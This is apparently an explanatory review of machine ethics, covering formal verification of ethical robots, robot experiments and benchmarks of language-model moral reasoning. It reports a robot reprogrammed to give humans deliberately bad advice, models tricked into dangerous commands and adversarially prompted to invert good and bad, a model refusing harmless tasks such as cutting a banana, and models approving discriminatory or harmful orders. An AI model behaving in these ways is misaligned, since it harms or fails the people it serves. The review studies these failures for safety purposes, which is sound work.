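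For every possible robot, there are therefore infinitely many controls that it will misjudge or never reach a verdict on. This assumes that the robot can compute only what an ordinary computer can, that it may face any program, and that its verdict must be right for signals of every length. The theorem gives no failure rate. Englert and colleagues accept that the bad cases may be rare and artificial, and explain that even defining a typical program is hard.

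The robot can't always determine whether the code is safe, even though it can decide what to do in either case. A code-inspection program with no moral reasoning would face the same limit. The difficulty therefore isn't a moral one, and the theorem is no reason to think that moral reasoning makes a robot less reliable.

The theorem refutes the promise of a machine that always acts rightly, but it is unclear that a human guard would do better. Englert and colleagues make no claim about people, since it is disputed whether human minds can do anything a computer can't. In practice, neither the guard nor the robot could check infinitely many signals.

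The problem remains even though the engineer's control always finishes, in time proportional to the length of its signal, because the signals can be of any length. Real robots also have limited time, which only makes the task harder. Limiting the signals' length would remove the impossibility, because the robot could then try them all. But there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ signals of 100 bits, and trying a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

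As a precaution, the robot could instead detain the engineer until it has established that her code is harmless. It would never release a guilty engineer, but it would hold some innocent ones forever. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act also has a moral side. In a military version of the thought experiment, armed drones must read the software of convoys of driverless cars, which terrorists may have altered, and destroy a convoy only if its code is malicious. If the drones hold fire, they spare the passengers but may let the convoy crash into other people.

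A better precaution is to make the engineer prove that her code is safe. Englert and colleagues recommend that makers of intelligent machines be required to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof is routine, even though no program can find one for every safe control program. An honest engineer can also write her control program to be easy to verify. The theorem limits what a robot can find out about arbitrary programs, but it is much less of an obstacle for programs designed to be checked.

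### How long the calculation takes

A program may be able to solve a problem in principle but take far too long. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³, and *intractable* if that number grows exponentially or faster. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) applies this distinction to consequence-based, duty-based and virtue-based ethics and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

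Suppose a machine judges actions by their consequences and an infallible oracle gives it the value of every outcome. Choosing the best of *n* single actions then takes about *n* comparisons. If the machine must consider several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, and can add them up, the work grows only in proportion to the number of values.

The difficulty comes with sequences of actions. Two actions together can have a different value from the sum of their separate values, and the order may matter too. For instance, a care robot might do well to call a nurse and then wake the patient, but badly to do it the other way round. If the robot has *n* actions available and can use each of them once, the number of sequences of up to *h* actions is

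*n* + *n*(*n* − 1) + … + *n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *h* + 1)

| Planning horizon (*h*) | Sequences with 4 actions | Sequences with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 820 |
| 4 | 64 | 5,860 |
| 10 | 64 (no longer ones exist) | 9,864,100 |

With 20 actions and a horizon of 20, there are about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ sequences, and a computer evaluating a billion per second would need about 210 years to check them all. A robot that has *n* actions and looks only two ahead compares at most *n*² sequences, which is tractable, but it will miss any harm that first appears at the third step.

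Real machines also have no oracle, but they could predict outcomes with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on others. Stenseke reports that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network, or even approximating them, is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The calculation is efficient for some simple networks, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the one before. But a designer who simplifies a network to make the calculation efficient may leave out an important connection.

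Following duties appears much easier to compute than weighing consequences. A machine with a stored rule for every situation could act after a single lookup. Stenseke cites earlier work in which checking a plan against duties took time proportional to the plan's length, while the corresponding utilitarian check was intractable on standard assumptions. However, the lookup gives the right action only if the machine has recognised the situation correctly and the rule is right in every situation of that kind.

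His analysis of the Golden Rule, treating others as you would like them to treat you, shows how much depends on this knowledge. An agent can apply the rule quickly by consulting only its own preferences, but a judge who did so could never send anyone to prison, since he wouldn't want to go there himself. Consulting everyone's preferences avoids this. With two possible actions, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, that takes 80 billion steps, which a fast computer could manage, but nobody knows all those preferences. Rules save time when the machine acts because somebody has gathered the knowledge beforehand, and Scheutz's objection to built-in precautions was that designers can't gather enough of it.

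Under virtue ethics, a good agent acts from dispositions it has acquired through experience. Stenseke therefore asks how hard these dispositions are to learn, measured by the number of examples a learner needs before its behaviour is close enough to the target. Arbitrarily bad distributions of training examples undermine any general guarantee about this number. Stenseke has also suggested reinforcement learning for artificial virtuous agents, but this adds another problem because it works by trial and error, and some errors are catastrophic.

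Most of these are worst-case results about finding the best answer. They don't rule out a fast program whose answers are usually good enough, and Stenseke presents the problem as a trade-off between optimality and efficiency. The difficulty also isn't specific to moral machines. In the simplest cases, adding moral values multiplies the work by a modest number, whereas planning further ahead can increase it enormously, and an amoral machine that planned equally far ahead would have the same problem.

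### Proofs about particular programs

*Formal verification* is the use of mathematics to prove that a program, or a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement. The most popular method is *model checking*. A model checker starts from the program's initial state, follows every branch the program could take under any inputs and chance events, and checks whether the requirement holds on all of them. Ordinary testing covers only some of the branches. The model must usually have a finite number of states, and few enough for the checker to explore them all.

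*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to an agent whose program represents its beliefs, its goals and the plans it is pursuing. People give the agent an ethical policy, which it uses to rank its plans. The researchers proved that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". In related work on autonomous vehicles, they proved that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and that it picks the least unethical plan if every plan violates some principle. Such an agent would still act if all its options were on a list of forbidden actions, but the proof does not show that its policy is good.

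In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) give an example of how much can go wrong around a verified component. They checked a *consequence engine*, a program that predicts the outcome of each action open to a robot, keeps the actions that are best for people and, among those, keeps the ones that are best for the robot. They first checked it alone, with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes (a person or the robot falling into a hole or having a collision). The checker covered all 65,536 resulting cases and established that the engine selects an action predicted to let a person fall into the hole only if every other action is predicted to do so too.

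The researchers then put the engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot was heading for a goal, and two people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. A second, probabilistic model checker found that one person never fell in and the other fell in 71.9% of the time. The engine's priorities were as intended, but the robot could not detect that anyone was in danger until a person had moved, and by then it had gone to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal.

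Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot believes a person is in danger, and believes it has a safe path to that person, it will never come to believe that the person has fallen in. This was true for both people, even though one of them usually fell. The requirement did not apply to that person because the robot had no safe path to them when they were in danger.

The requirement is also about the robot's beliefs. Suppose a robot with a real camera mistakes a person in a dark coat for a shadow. The robot doesn't believe anyone is in danger, so it satisfies the requirement whatever happens next. It would also satisfy the requirement if it saw the danger but failed to notice the fall. These errors could not arise in the simulation, because the robot learned when a person was in danger directly from the program that ran the world. The proof would still be valid for a robot whose camera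 allowed such errors.

### A verified layer for a real robot

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built what they describe as the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning. It adds an ethical layer between the software that proposes tasks and the software that turns them into movements. The layer simulates each proposed task. If every task would leave a person too close to danger, a planner suggests new ones, such as walking into the person's path. A decision module then compares the tasks using Asimov's laws in order of priority, and a recorder logs every step. Unlike Arkin's governor, this layer can start an action itself, such as a rescue. The researchers chose Asimov's laws for being simple and well known, and acknowledge the laws' shortcomings.

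To make a proof possible, the new module compares tasks on one criterion at a time. An earlier version combined everything into a single score, but arbitrary numbers can give a model checker infinitely many states to explore. The comparisons must also never form a cycle, or no task would be best and the module would not select one. GenEth's principle from the six driving cases would fail this requirement, because it can rank each of two actions above the other.

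The researchers verified the decision module, but its choices depend on the simulation's predictions. The simulation assumes that a person walks in a straight line towards some object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot. If the person suddenly turns round, the module may correctly choose the best task according to a prediction that is wrong. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they say it is possible to show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". They mean that its choices follow from its beliefs and its rules, which is a weaker requirement than the one Purves, Jenkins and Strawser set for a soldier.

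More recent research extends verification to other kinds of model. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) represents risk-based ethical decisions as *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens move between places as events occur. Analysts can use them to work out what states a system can reach. The paper also uses fuzzy logic, which allows a statement such as "the risk is high" to be partly true. This suits vague inputs such as GenEth's mild speeding, though somebody still has to score them.

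*Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying an AI system's ethics throughout its development, with adjustable priorities for resolving conflicts between principles. It also describes recent work by Priya and Rao, who used a logic of obligation and time to analyse COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and loan-prediction systems. With time included, a requirement can cover a whole course of behaviour, for example that a care robot must report a missed dose within an hour. Ghosh and Smith have used a similar approach for an autonomous drone, accounting for changes in its surroundings.

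*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) described formal verification of entire complex systems as unrealistic, partly because some components don't work with symbols and partly because the calculations become too large. It also expected difficulties with machines that learn new ethical principles. The robot proofs fit this assessment, since they cover only a small reasoner with explicit rules and leave out the robot's camera.

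### What testing can show

Tests can cover what these proofs leave out, because a realistic trial involves the camera, the reasoner and the motors together. But they are a slow way to rule out rare failures. Suppose a robot fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

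(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Testers therefore need about 30,000 failure-free trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. (The 3,000 engagements in the example of Lucas's test come from the same formula.) If the robot fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and testers need about 47,000 trials.

Testers must also run the trials in the conditions in which people will use the robot. Suppose they run 300 trials in each of 100 rooms, and whether the robot fails depends entirely on the room. The 30,000 trials then provide only as much evidence as 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.01%. After a software update, testers may have to start their trials again, whereas they can simply rerun a model checker on the new version.

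Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States were killing about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The result would apply only to roads and weather like those in the test.

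Common failures take far fewer trials to find than rare ones. If a care robot's camera misreads the scene one time in twenty, about 60 trials have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Testers could therefore use trials to find frequent errors in perception and a model checker to find rare errors in the rules. Rare errors in perception would remain, because the proofs do not cover the camera and only a very long series of trials could rule out such errors.

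## Experiments with robots

Few researchers have tested moral reasoning in physical robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had put moral principles into real robots: the Andersons' Nao, which reminded people to take their medicine, and some small wheeled robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Other researchers had worked on paper or, like Arkin, in simulation.

### Saving one robot, or two

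The Bristol robots ran the consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues later modelled and checked. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, put it in an e-puck, a small wheeled robot they called A. A second e-puck, H, stood in for a human being. H drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles, but it could not detect a "hole" 60 cm square that existed only in the software. Twice a second, A's program ran this loop:

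1. A camera tracking system reports where each robot is and which way it is heading.
2. The program lists about 30 actions, mostly moves to points on a grid around the hole and A's goal.
3. It simulates the next ten seconds for each action, assuming that H keeps going straight.
4. It scores the danger to each robot.
5. If H is equally safe whatever A does, the program picks an action that is safe for A. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for H, even if A is worse off.

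The paper illustrates the last two steps with four actions, scoring a fall as 10, a slow collision as 4 and safety as 0. If A stands still or steers left, it is safe but the person falls. If A drives straight on, both fall. The program selects the fourth action, steering right, in which A bumps into the person before she reaches the hole and each of them scores 4.

In the first trial, A was alone and always avoided the hole. In the second, H drove towards the hole, and in every run A left its route and approached H, whose own obstacle avoidance then turned it away. In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole from the same distance. The published percentages give these results for its 33 runs:

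| Robots saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

*On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) shows a run in which A "dithers" and saves neither robot. The engine ranked neither H nor the second robot above the other, so A tried to go to both. The engine also kept no memory of its last choice. This lack of memory had helped when there was one robot to save, because each new simulation corrected the errors of the one before. With two to save, it meant that nothing kept A on course for the robot it had first chosen. A succeeded when small differences in starting position or timing made one robot appear to be in danger first, so it would probably have failed more often if the laboratory had controlled these more precisely.

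The proofs by Dennis and colleagues suggest that A's priorities were not at fault. A lacked a way to break a tie, which Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That seems too scrupulous when the two robots are identical, since choosing one at random and sticking with it would be better than saving neither. The question would be harder if one of them stood for a child. They also didn't run the obvious comparison with a robot that goes to the nearer H and ignores the other until the first is safe, which might have saved more with less moral reasoning.

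The trials made the rest of A's task easy. The tracking system supplied every position, the programmers had entered the hole in advance, and H reliably turned away when A came close, which a person might not do. Winfield calls A "minimally ethical" and doesn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, he explains that A's ethics are consequentialist because a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with duties or virtues.

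### One line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, gave a similar engine to a Nao robot and had it play a game with a second Nao, which represented a human. The floor had two buttons, one of which earned a reward and the other a penalty. Only the first robot had information about which was which. About once a second, its program inferred from the second robot's direction which button that robot was approaching, then compared five actions for the first robot: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button. The program was built on the assumption that the second robot would go to whichever button the first pointed at.

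For each action, the program predicted how far from the wrong button each player would end up. It converted that distance, *d*, into a score:

*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A player on the wrong button (*d* = 0) scores 0.08, and one at a distance of 1 scores almost 1. A single line of code determined whose score the robot maximised.

| Version | What the robot maximises | If the human heads for the wrong button | If she heads for the right button |
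|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Points to the right button | Does nothing |
| Competitive | Its own score | Walks to the right button itself | Walks to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button |

The researchers plotted 18 runs, three for each combination of version and the human's first choice, and the robot behaved as the table describes.

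Anyone who can edit the code can therefore make a helpful robot cheat. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation. People can also tamper with simpler machines, for instance by taking the guard off a lawn mower, but the aggressive Nao does harm through advice that the human trusts and follows.

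A programmer could also type the minus sign by accident. That mistake would be obvious in the first trial, because the robot would give bad advice every time. A subtler error, such as giving slightly too much weight to the interests of the robot's owner, might appear only when those interests conflicted with the user's, and a short test might not include such a case.

The experiment is a weaker argument against moral reasoning than its title suggests. The danger comes from the robot's ability to predict and influence people, and a sales robot with the same ability and no ethics could mislead them just as well. But a robot that protects people by predicting what they will do needs this ability, so its failures can be worse than those of a machine without it. Only one of the three versions was safe, although all of them did what their code required and anyone who had read the crucial line could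 have predicted their behaviour.

### Robots that refuse

People can misuse a robot without touching its code, simply by giving it a harmful order. Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a robot that can reject an instruction and explain why. They based it on what linguists call felicity conditions, which, as IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* explains, concern whether the listener understands a request and can carry it out. Before obeying, the program checks five things:

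- *Knowledge*: whether the robot knows how to do the task.
- *Capacity*: whether it is physically able to.
- *Timing*: whether it can do the task now, given its other goals.
- *Obligation*: whether its social role obliges it to obey this speaker.
- *Permissibility*: whether the task would break a norm.

Only the last two have much to do with morality. A robot that refuses because it has no arms isn't exercising judgement.

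Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* describes a demonstration in which a person told a small robot to walk forward near the edge of a table. The robot's sonar detected no floor ahead, so it refused and said why. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch the robot and gave the order again. This time the robot stepped off the table, and the person caught it.

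This is more flexible than a fixed rule against walking off tables. However, the robot had no evidence that the promise would be kept except the promise itself, which a liar could also have made. By explaining its refusal, the robot also shows a liar what to promise. Here only the robot was at risk, but a care robot that accepted "the doctor said it's fine" as readily could hurt a patient. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues call the rejection dialogues their own robots can manage "rudimentary".

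### Constitutions for robots

Engineers had to program the robots in these experiments condition by condition. They can now write a robot's rules in ordinary English, because vision-language models, which take in both text and images, can apply written rules to a scene. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call a set of such rules a *constitution* and put it at the start of every prompt to the robot's model. They built a benchmark called ASIMOV to compare constitutions. It is unrelated to the US military research programme of the same name.

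They had models write most of the rules:

1. An image generator adds a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, to a photograph of a home or office.
2. A language model proposes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with a rule against the bad ones. One such rule is never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
3. A merging program goes through a long list of these rules and adds each one to the constitution only if it is new and doesn't conflict with the others.
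4. A language model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, then amends the rule to cover it. Taken literally, Asimov's First Law forbids surgery, so the amended version tells the robot to minimise harm.

To score a constitution, the researchers gave a model a scene and an instruction and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. The score is the percentage of answers that matched human raters' labels of the instructions as undesirable or not. Some questions came from images and others from hospital injury reports or invented dilemmas. In a second, adversarial test, the researchers prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

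| Constitution | Ordinary test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues emphasise the average of the two tests, which is 84.3% with the longest constitution in the table and 58.6% with no constitution. Most of this difference comes from the adversarial test, since the improvement in the ordinary test is only about four points. The lead of the best of the 339 constitutions they tried is probably partly due to luck. The model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, which may have lowered its score.

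Two of the constitutions in the table led to worse results in the ordinary test than using no constitution. Results also depended on the model. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. Adding moral rules can therefore raise or lower accuracy, so designers have to test each combination of rules and model.

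The longest constitution has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Few owners would read it, so it loses much of the transparency that makes written rules attractive. It also slows the model down.

In a live demonstration over video, the model allowed a user to cut a banana but not to use the knife on a hand. In another session, it refused to let the user cut a banana or an egg, and its stated reasons were that bananas are fragile and eggs are living things. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana refusal as a failure of common sense but say that people disagree about the egg.

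They also considered a case in which an attacker had tricked a robot's main model into giving dangerous driving commands, such as one to hit a pedestrian. A second model checked seven such commands. It caught all seven with some constitutions, and also with no constitution, as long as the prompt told it to reason step by step and to disregard claims that the situation wasn't real. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%, at 95% confidence.

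### Knowing about a hazard and acting on it

The benchmark's successor, ASIMOV-2.0, tests models' understanding of the physical world more directly. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) based the benchmark's 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos on injury reports from American hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action on the risk.

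GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury from text 92.3% of the time on average. The best model was right about the effect of an action only 74% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks from video than from text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. Smaller models generally did worse, which matters because a robot often needs a model fast enough to run on board.

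In another part of the test, models received a particular robot's limits, such as having to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More time to reason generally helped, although the GPT models did not improve steadily. Jindal and colleagues then trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 examples of listing each object, checking it against the limit and only then answering. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the other models, and its reasoning became about half as long. This supports the idea that explicit reasoning can make a robot safer, although the model was reasoning about grippers and weights rather than right and wrong.

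Google has since released a newer model for directing robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it only when the area is clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. Both announcements leave the detailed safety results to a technical report. The company combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards rather than relying on the model's judgement alone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

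Researchers have tested whether robots run by language models refuse dangerous orders, mostly in simulated homes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, a test of 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and reports that the systems refused only 5–10% of those. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) likewise reports that the most cautious of eight systems refused 10%. These results date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

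A second test, AgentSafe, scores perception, planning and execution separately. Some models perceived hazards well but almost never refused dangerous instructions. Their weak stage comes after perception, unlike in the invented example of the medicine round, so a better camera would help little.

Refusal is also the wrong response to many household dangers. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that danger may arise while a robot carries out a harmless order. If a cloth ends up near the hob while a robot is cooking, the robot should move the cloth and carry on. IS-Bench tests this with 161 household scenarios. Prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the task. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) builds hazards into tasks for simulated robot arms, so an arm can complete its task and still fail on safety. *RT-Safe* (2026)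 tests agents in real time, where a slow decision can cause harm, as A's dithering did.

A count of accidents would miss some harmful behaviour, such as discrimination. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on robot tasks such as rescuing people, helping at home and choosing a facial expression, and varied the description of the person involved. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024) adds that models gave some groups lower priority for rescue. Models also accepted orders to take away people's mobility aids. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model approved at least one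 command that could cause serious harm.

The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so it is weak evidence of how often current models would do the same. "At least one" command is also a low bar for finding fault with a model, but it is enough under the researchers' own standard, which keeps a system that fails a safety test out of use until its makers have found and fixed the cause.

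### From the laboratory to the home

Researchers can expose a mechanism that nobody planned, such as dithering, in a few dozen runs because they can arrange the situation that triggers it. Because the situation is arranged, those runs can't show how often a robot will fail in use. A failed in 14 of 33 runs, which puts its failure rate between about 27% and 59% at 95% confidence, but only when two identical robots are equally far from the hole. Such ties would cause failures in about 4% of real rescues if they occurred in one rescue in ten, and in about 0.04% if they occurred in one in a thousand. The experiment provides no evidence about how common they are.

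Benchmarks have the same problem, which can make an overcautious robot look good. Suppose a household robot receives 10,000 instructions a year, of which ten are dangerous. A robot that refuses 10% of dangerous instructions will accept nine of them. A stricter robot that refuses 90% will accept only one, but if it also refuses 5% of harmless instructions, it will turn down about 500 reasonable requests a year, and its owner may well switch the safeguard off. On a test with SafeAgentBench's mix of tasks, the stricter robot would wrongly refuse only 15 of the 300 harmless ones and would look like a clear improvement. Choosing between the two robots requires data on what people ask robots to do at home, which tests in a simulated kitchen can't provide.

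## Tests of language models as moral reasoners

Even without a constitution, the model in Google DeepMind's robot tests usually agreed with human raters about which instructions were undesirable, although nobody had programmed its verdicts. A language model learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing, much of it by people arguing about right and wrong. Its makers then train it to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. A model trained this way can give a fluent opinion on almost any moral problem.

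In the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher recalls that earlier systems did so badly, even minimal moral competence seemed out of reach. That changed when companies began training models to follow instructions. Machine ethicists, who had been asking how to give machines moral judgement, now also had to find out how reliable the models' existing judgement was.

Delphi, from 2021, was an early attempt to train a language model specifically to give moral verdicts. It learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as more consistent than earlier models when the context changed slightly, with answers that many people found intuitive. General-purpose models soon gave moral verdicts without special training. The larger ones agree closely with the overall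 preferences in the Moral Machine data, but they exaggerate them by almost always choosing the option that people only tend to prefer. A car that relied on such a model might turn a modest majority preference into a fixed rule.

### Good answers and good reasons

A hospital that wants a model's help in allocating organs for transplant needs to know how the model will judge patients unlike any in its tests. Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, say that good answers are not enough to establish this. Their article, published in Nature, distinguishes moral performance from *moral competence*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. (This is narrower than Malle and Scheutz's use of the term, which also covers blame and apology.) Their case for testing competence runs roughly as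 follows:

1. People will use models in many more situations than anyone can test.
2. A model may answer a test question well for an irrelevant reason, such as having seen the question before, and then answer badly where that reason is absent.
3. A model that responds to the relevant considerations should also do well in new situations where the same considerations matter.
4. So evidence of competence is better evidence of future conduct than a high score alone.

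UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine, quotes the article's claim that proof of competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This is plausible for open-ended uses. For a narrow and stable job, testers could instead sample the cases the model will handle and count its mistakes, regardless of its reasons. The third step also assumes that a model that identifies the right considerations will weigh them sensibly and act accordingly.

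Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to measuring competence:

- *The facsimile problem.* A model may imitate moral reasoning that it has read. Most published dilemmas, along with the commentary on them, are probably in its training data.
- *Moral multidimensionality.* Many considerations bear on a moral decision, and their relevance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.
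- *Moral pluralism.* Standards differ between cultures and professions, and companies sell the same few models all over the world.

To deal with the first obstacle, Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, which use new cases that resemble familiar ones but call for a different answer. In their example, a man donates sperm so that his son and daughter-in-law can have a child. The child's father would also be the child's half-brother, which sounds like incest. They say a model fails if it objects for reasons that apply only to typical cases of incest. In *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb give their students two versions of a similar case. In one, the husband's father insists on sleeping with the wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everybody knows and consents. A competent judge should treat the two differently and be able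 to explain why.

Other tests would change one detail of a case at a time, including details that shouldn't matter, and repeat the case in several formats. A tester could also argue with the model after it answers. The model does badly if it abandons an appropriate answer under pressure, or if it reaches one only after the tester supplies the evidence. Pluralism is harder to test for, because testers have to decide what range of answers is acceptable in each culture. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write such tests. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the article, told UAB Reporter that he did not think current systems had moral competence but thought future ones might.

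All of these tests still rely on inferring the model's reasons from its outputs. A model that passes a hundred pairs like the sperm-donation cases could be responding to consent and honesty, or to words that happen to accompany them in every pair. More varied pairs make the second explanation less likely, but if they are published, later models may memorise the answers.

### What most tests leave out

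In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethics between 2020 and 2025. Their counts show how far the field was from the tests that Haas and colleagues want.

| What the evaluation did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference standard | 52 |
| Asked for a justification | 33 |
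| Checked consistency over similar or repeated questions | 28 |
| Tested whether users could steer the model towards another moral outlook | 13 |
| Tested whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 |
| Let the model act in an interactive scenario | 2 |
| Gave the model raw information to pick the moral details from | 1 |

The last row matters most for a robot. Nearly every test describes a situation in a few sentences, and the writer has already selected the relevant facts. Tolmeijer and colleagues found the same problem in older ethical machines, where people prepared most of the input by hand.

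Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising missing information. On standard vignettes, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. High scores on standard vignettes may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would handle a nurse's notes or a day of camera footage.

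*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) is meant to score a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, some about advising a person and some about an AI system acting by itself. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, one for each dilemma, with at least 20 criteria each. Every criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). A second language model reads the tested model's reasoning and marks which criteria it meets. A response scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the opposite.

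Suppose a rubric for a patient who refuses a pill has only four criteria (real ones are much longer):

- notes that the patient is a competent adult (+3)
- weighs her autonomy against the harm of a missed dose (+2)
- suggests telling the doctor (+1)
- advises hiding the pill in her food (−3)

If the score is the share of the total weight that the model handles correctly, a response that notes her competence, suggests telling the doctor and does not advise hiding the pill gets 7 out of 9, or 78%. The same response with advice to hide the pill added gets 44%, which is more than the 33% for a response that contains nothing useful or harmful. A model can therefore have a good average score despite giving bad advice, so users need to see the scores for harm separately.

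*How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* reports that models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5% on integrating competing considerations and justifying the trade-offs. Chiu and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did.

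The model that Chiu and colleagues chose as judge makes mistakes. It scored about 76% on the group of responses it judged least accurately, using a measure that accounts for both missed criteria and false alarms. When a model's maker keeps its full reasoning private, the judge works from a generated summary. Low scores can also be misleading. RIET Lab tested twelve leading models on applying moral principles and traced a large share of their low marks to the required output format and the framing of the task.

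### The same dilemma in other words

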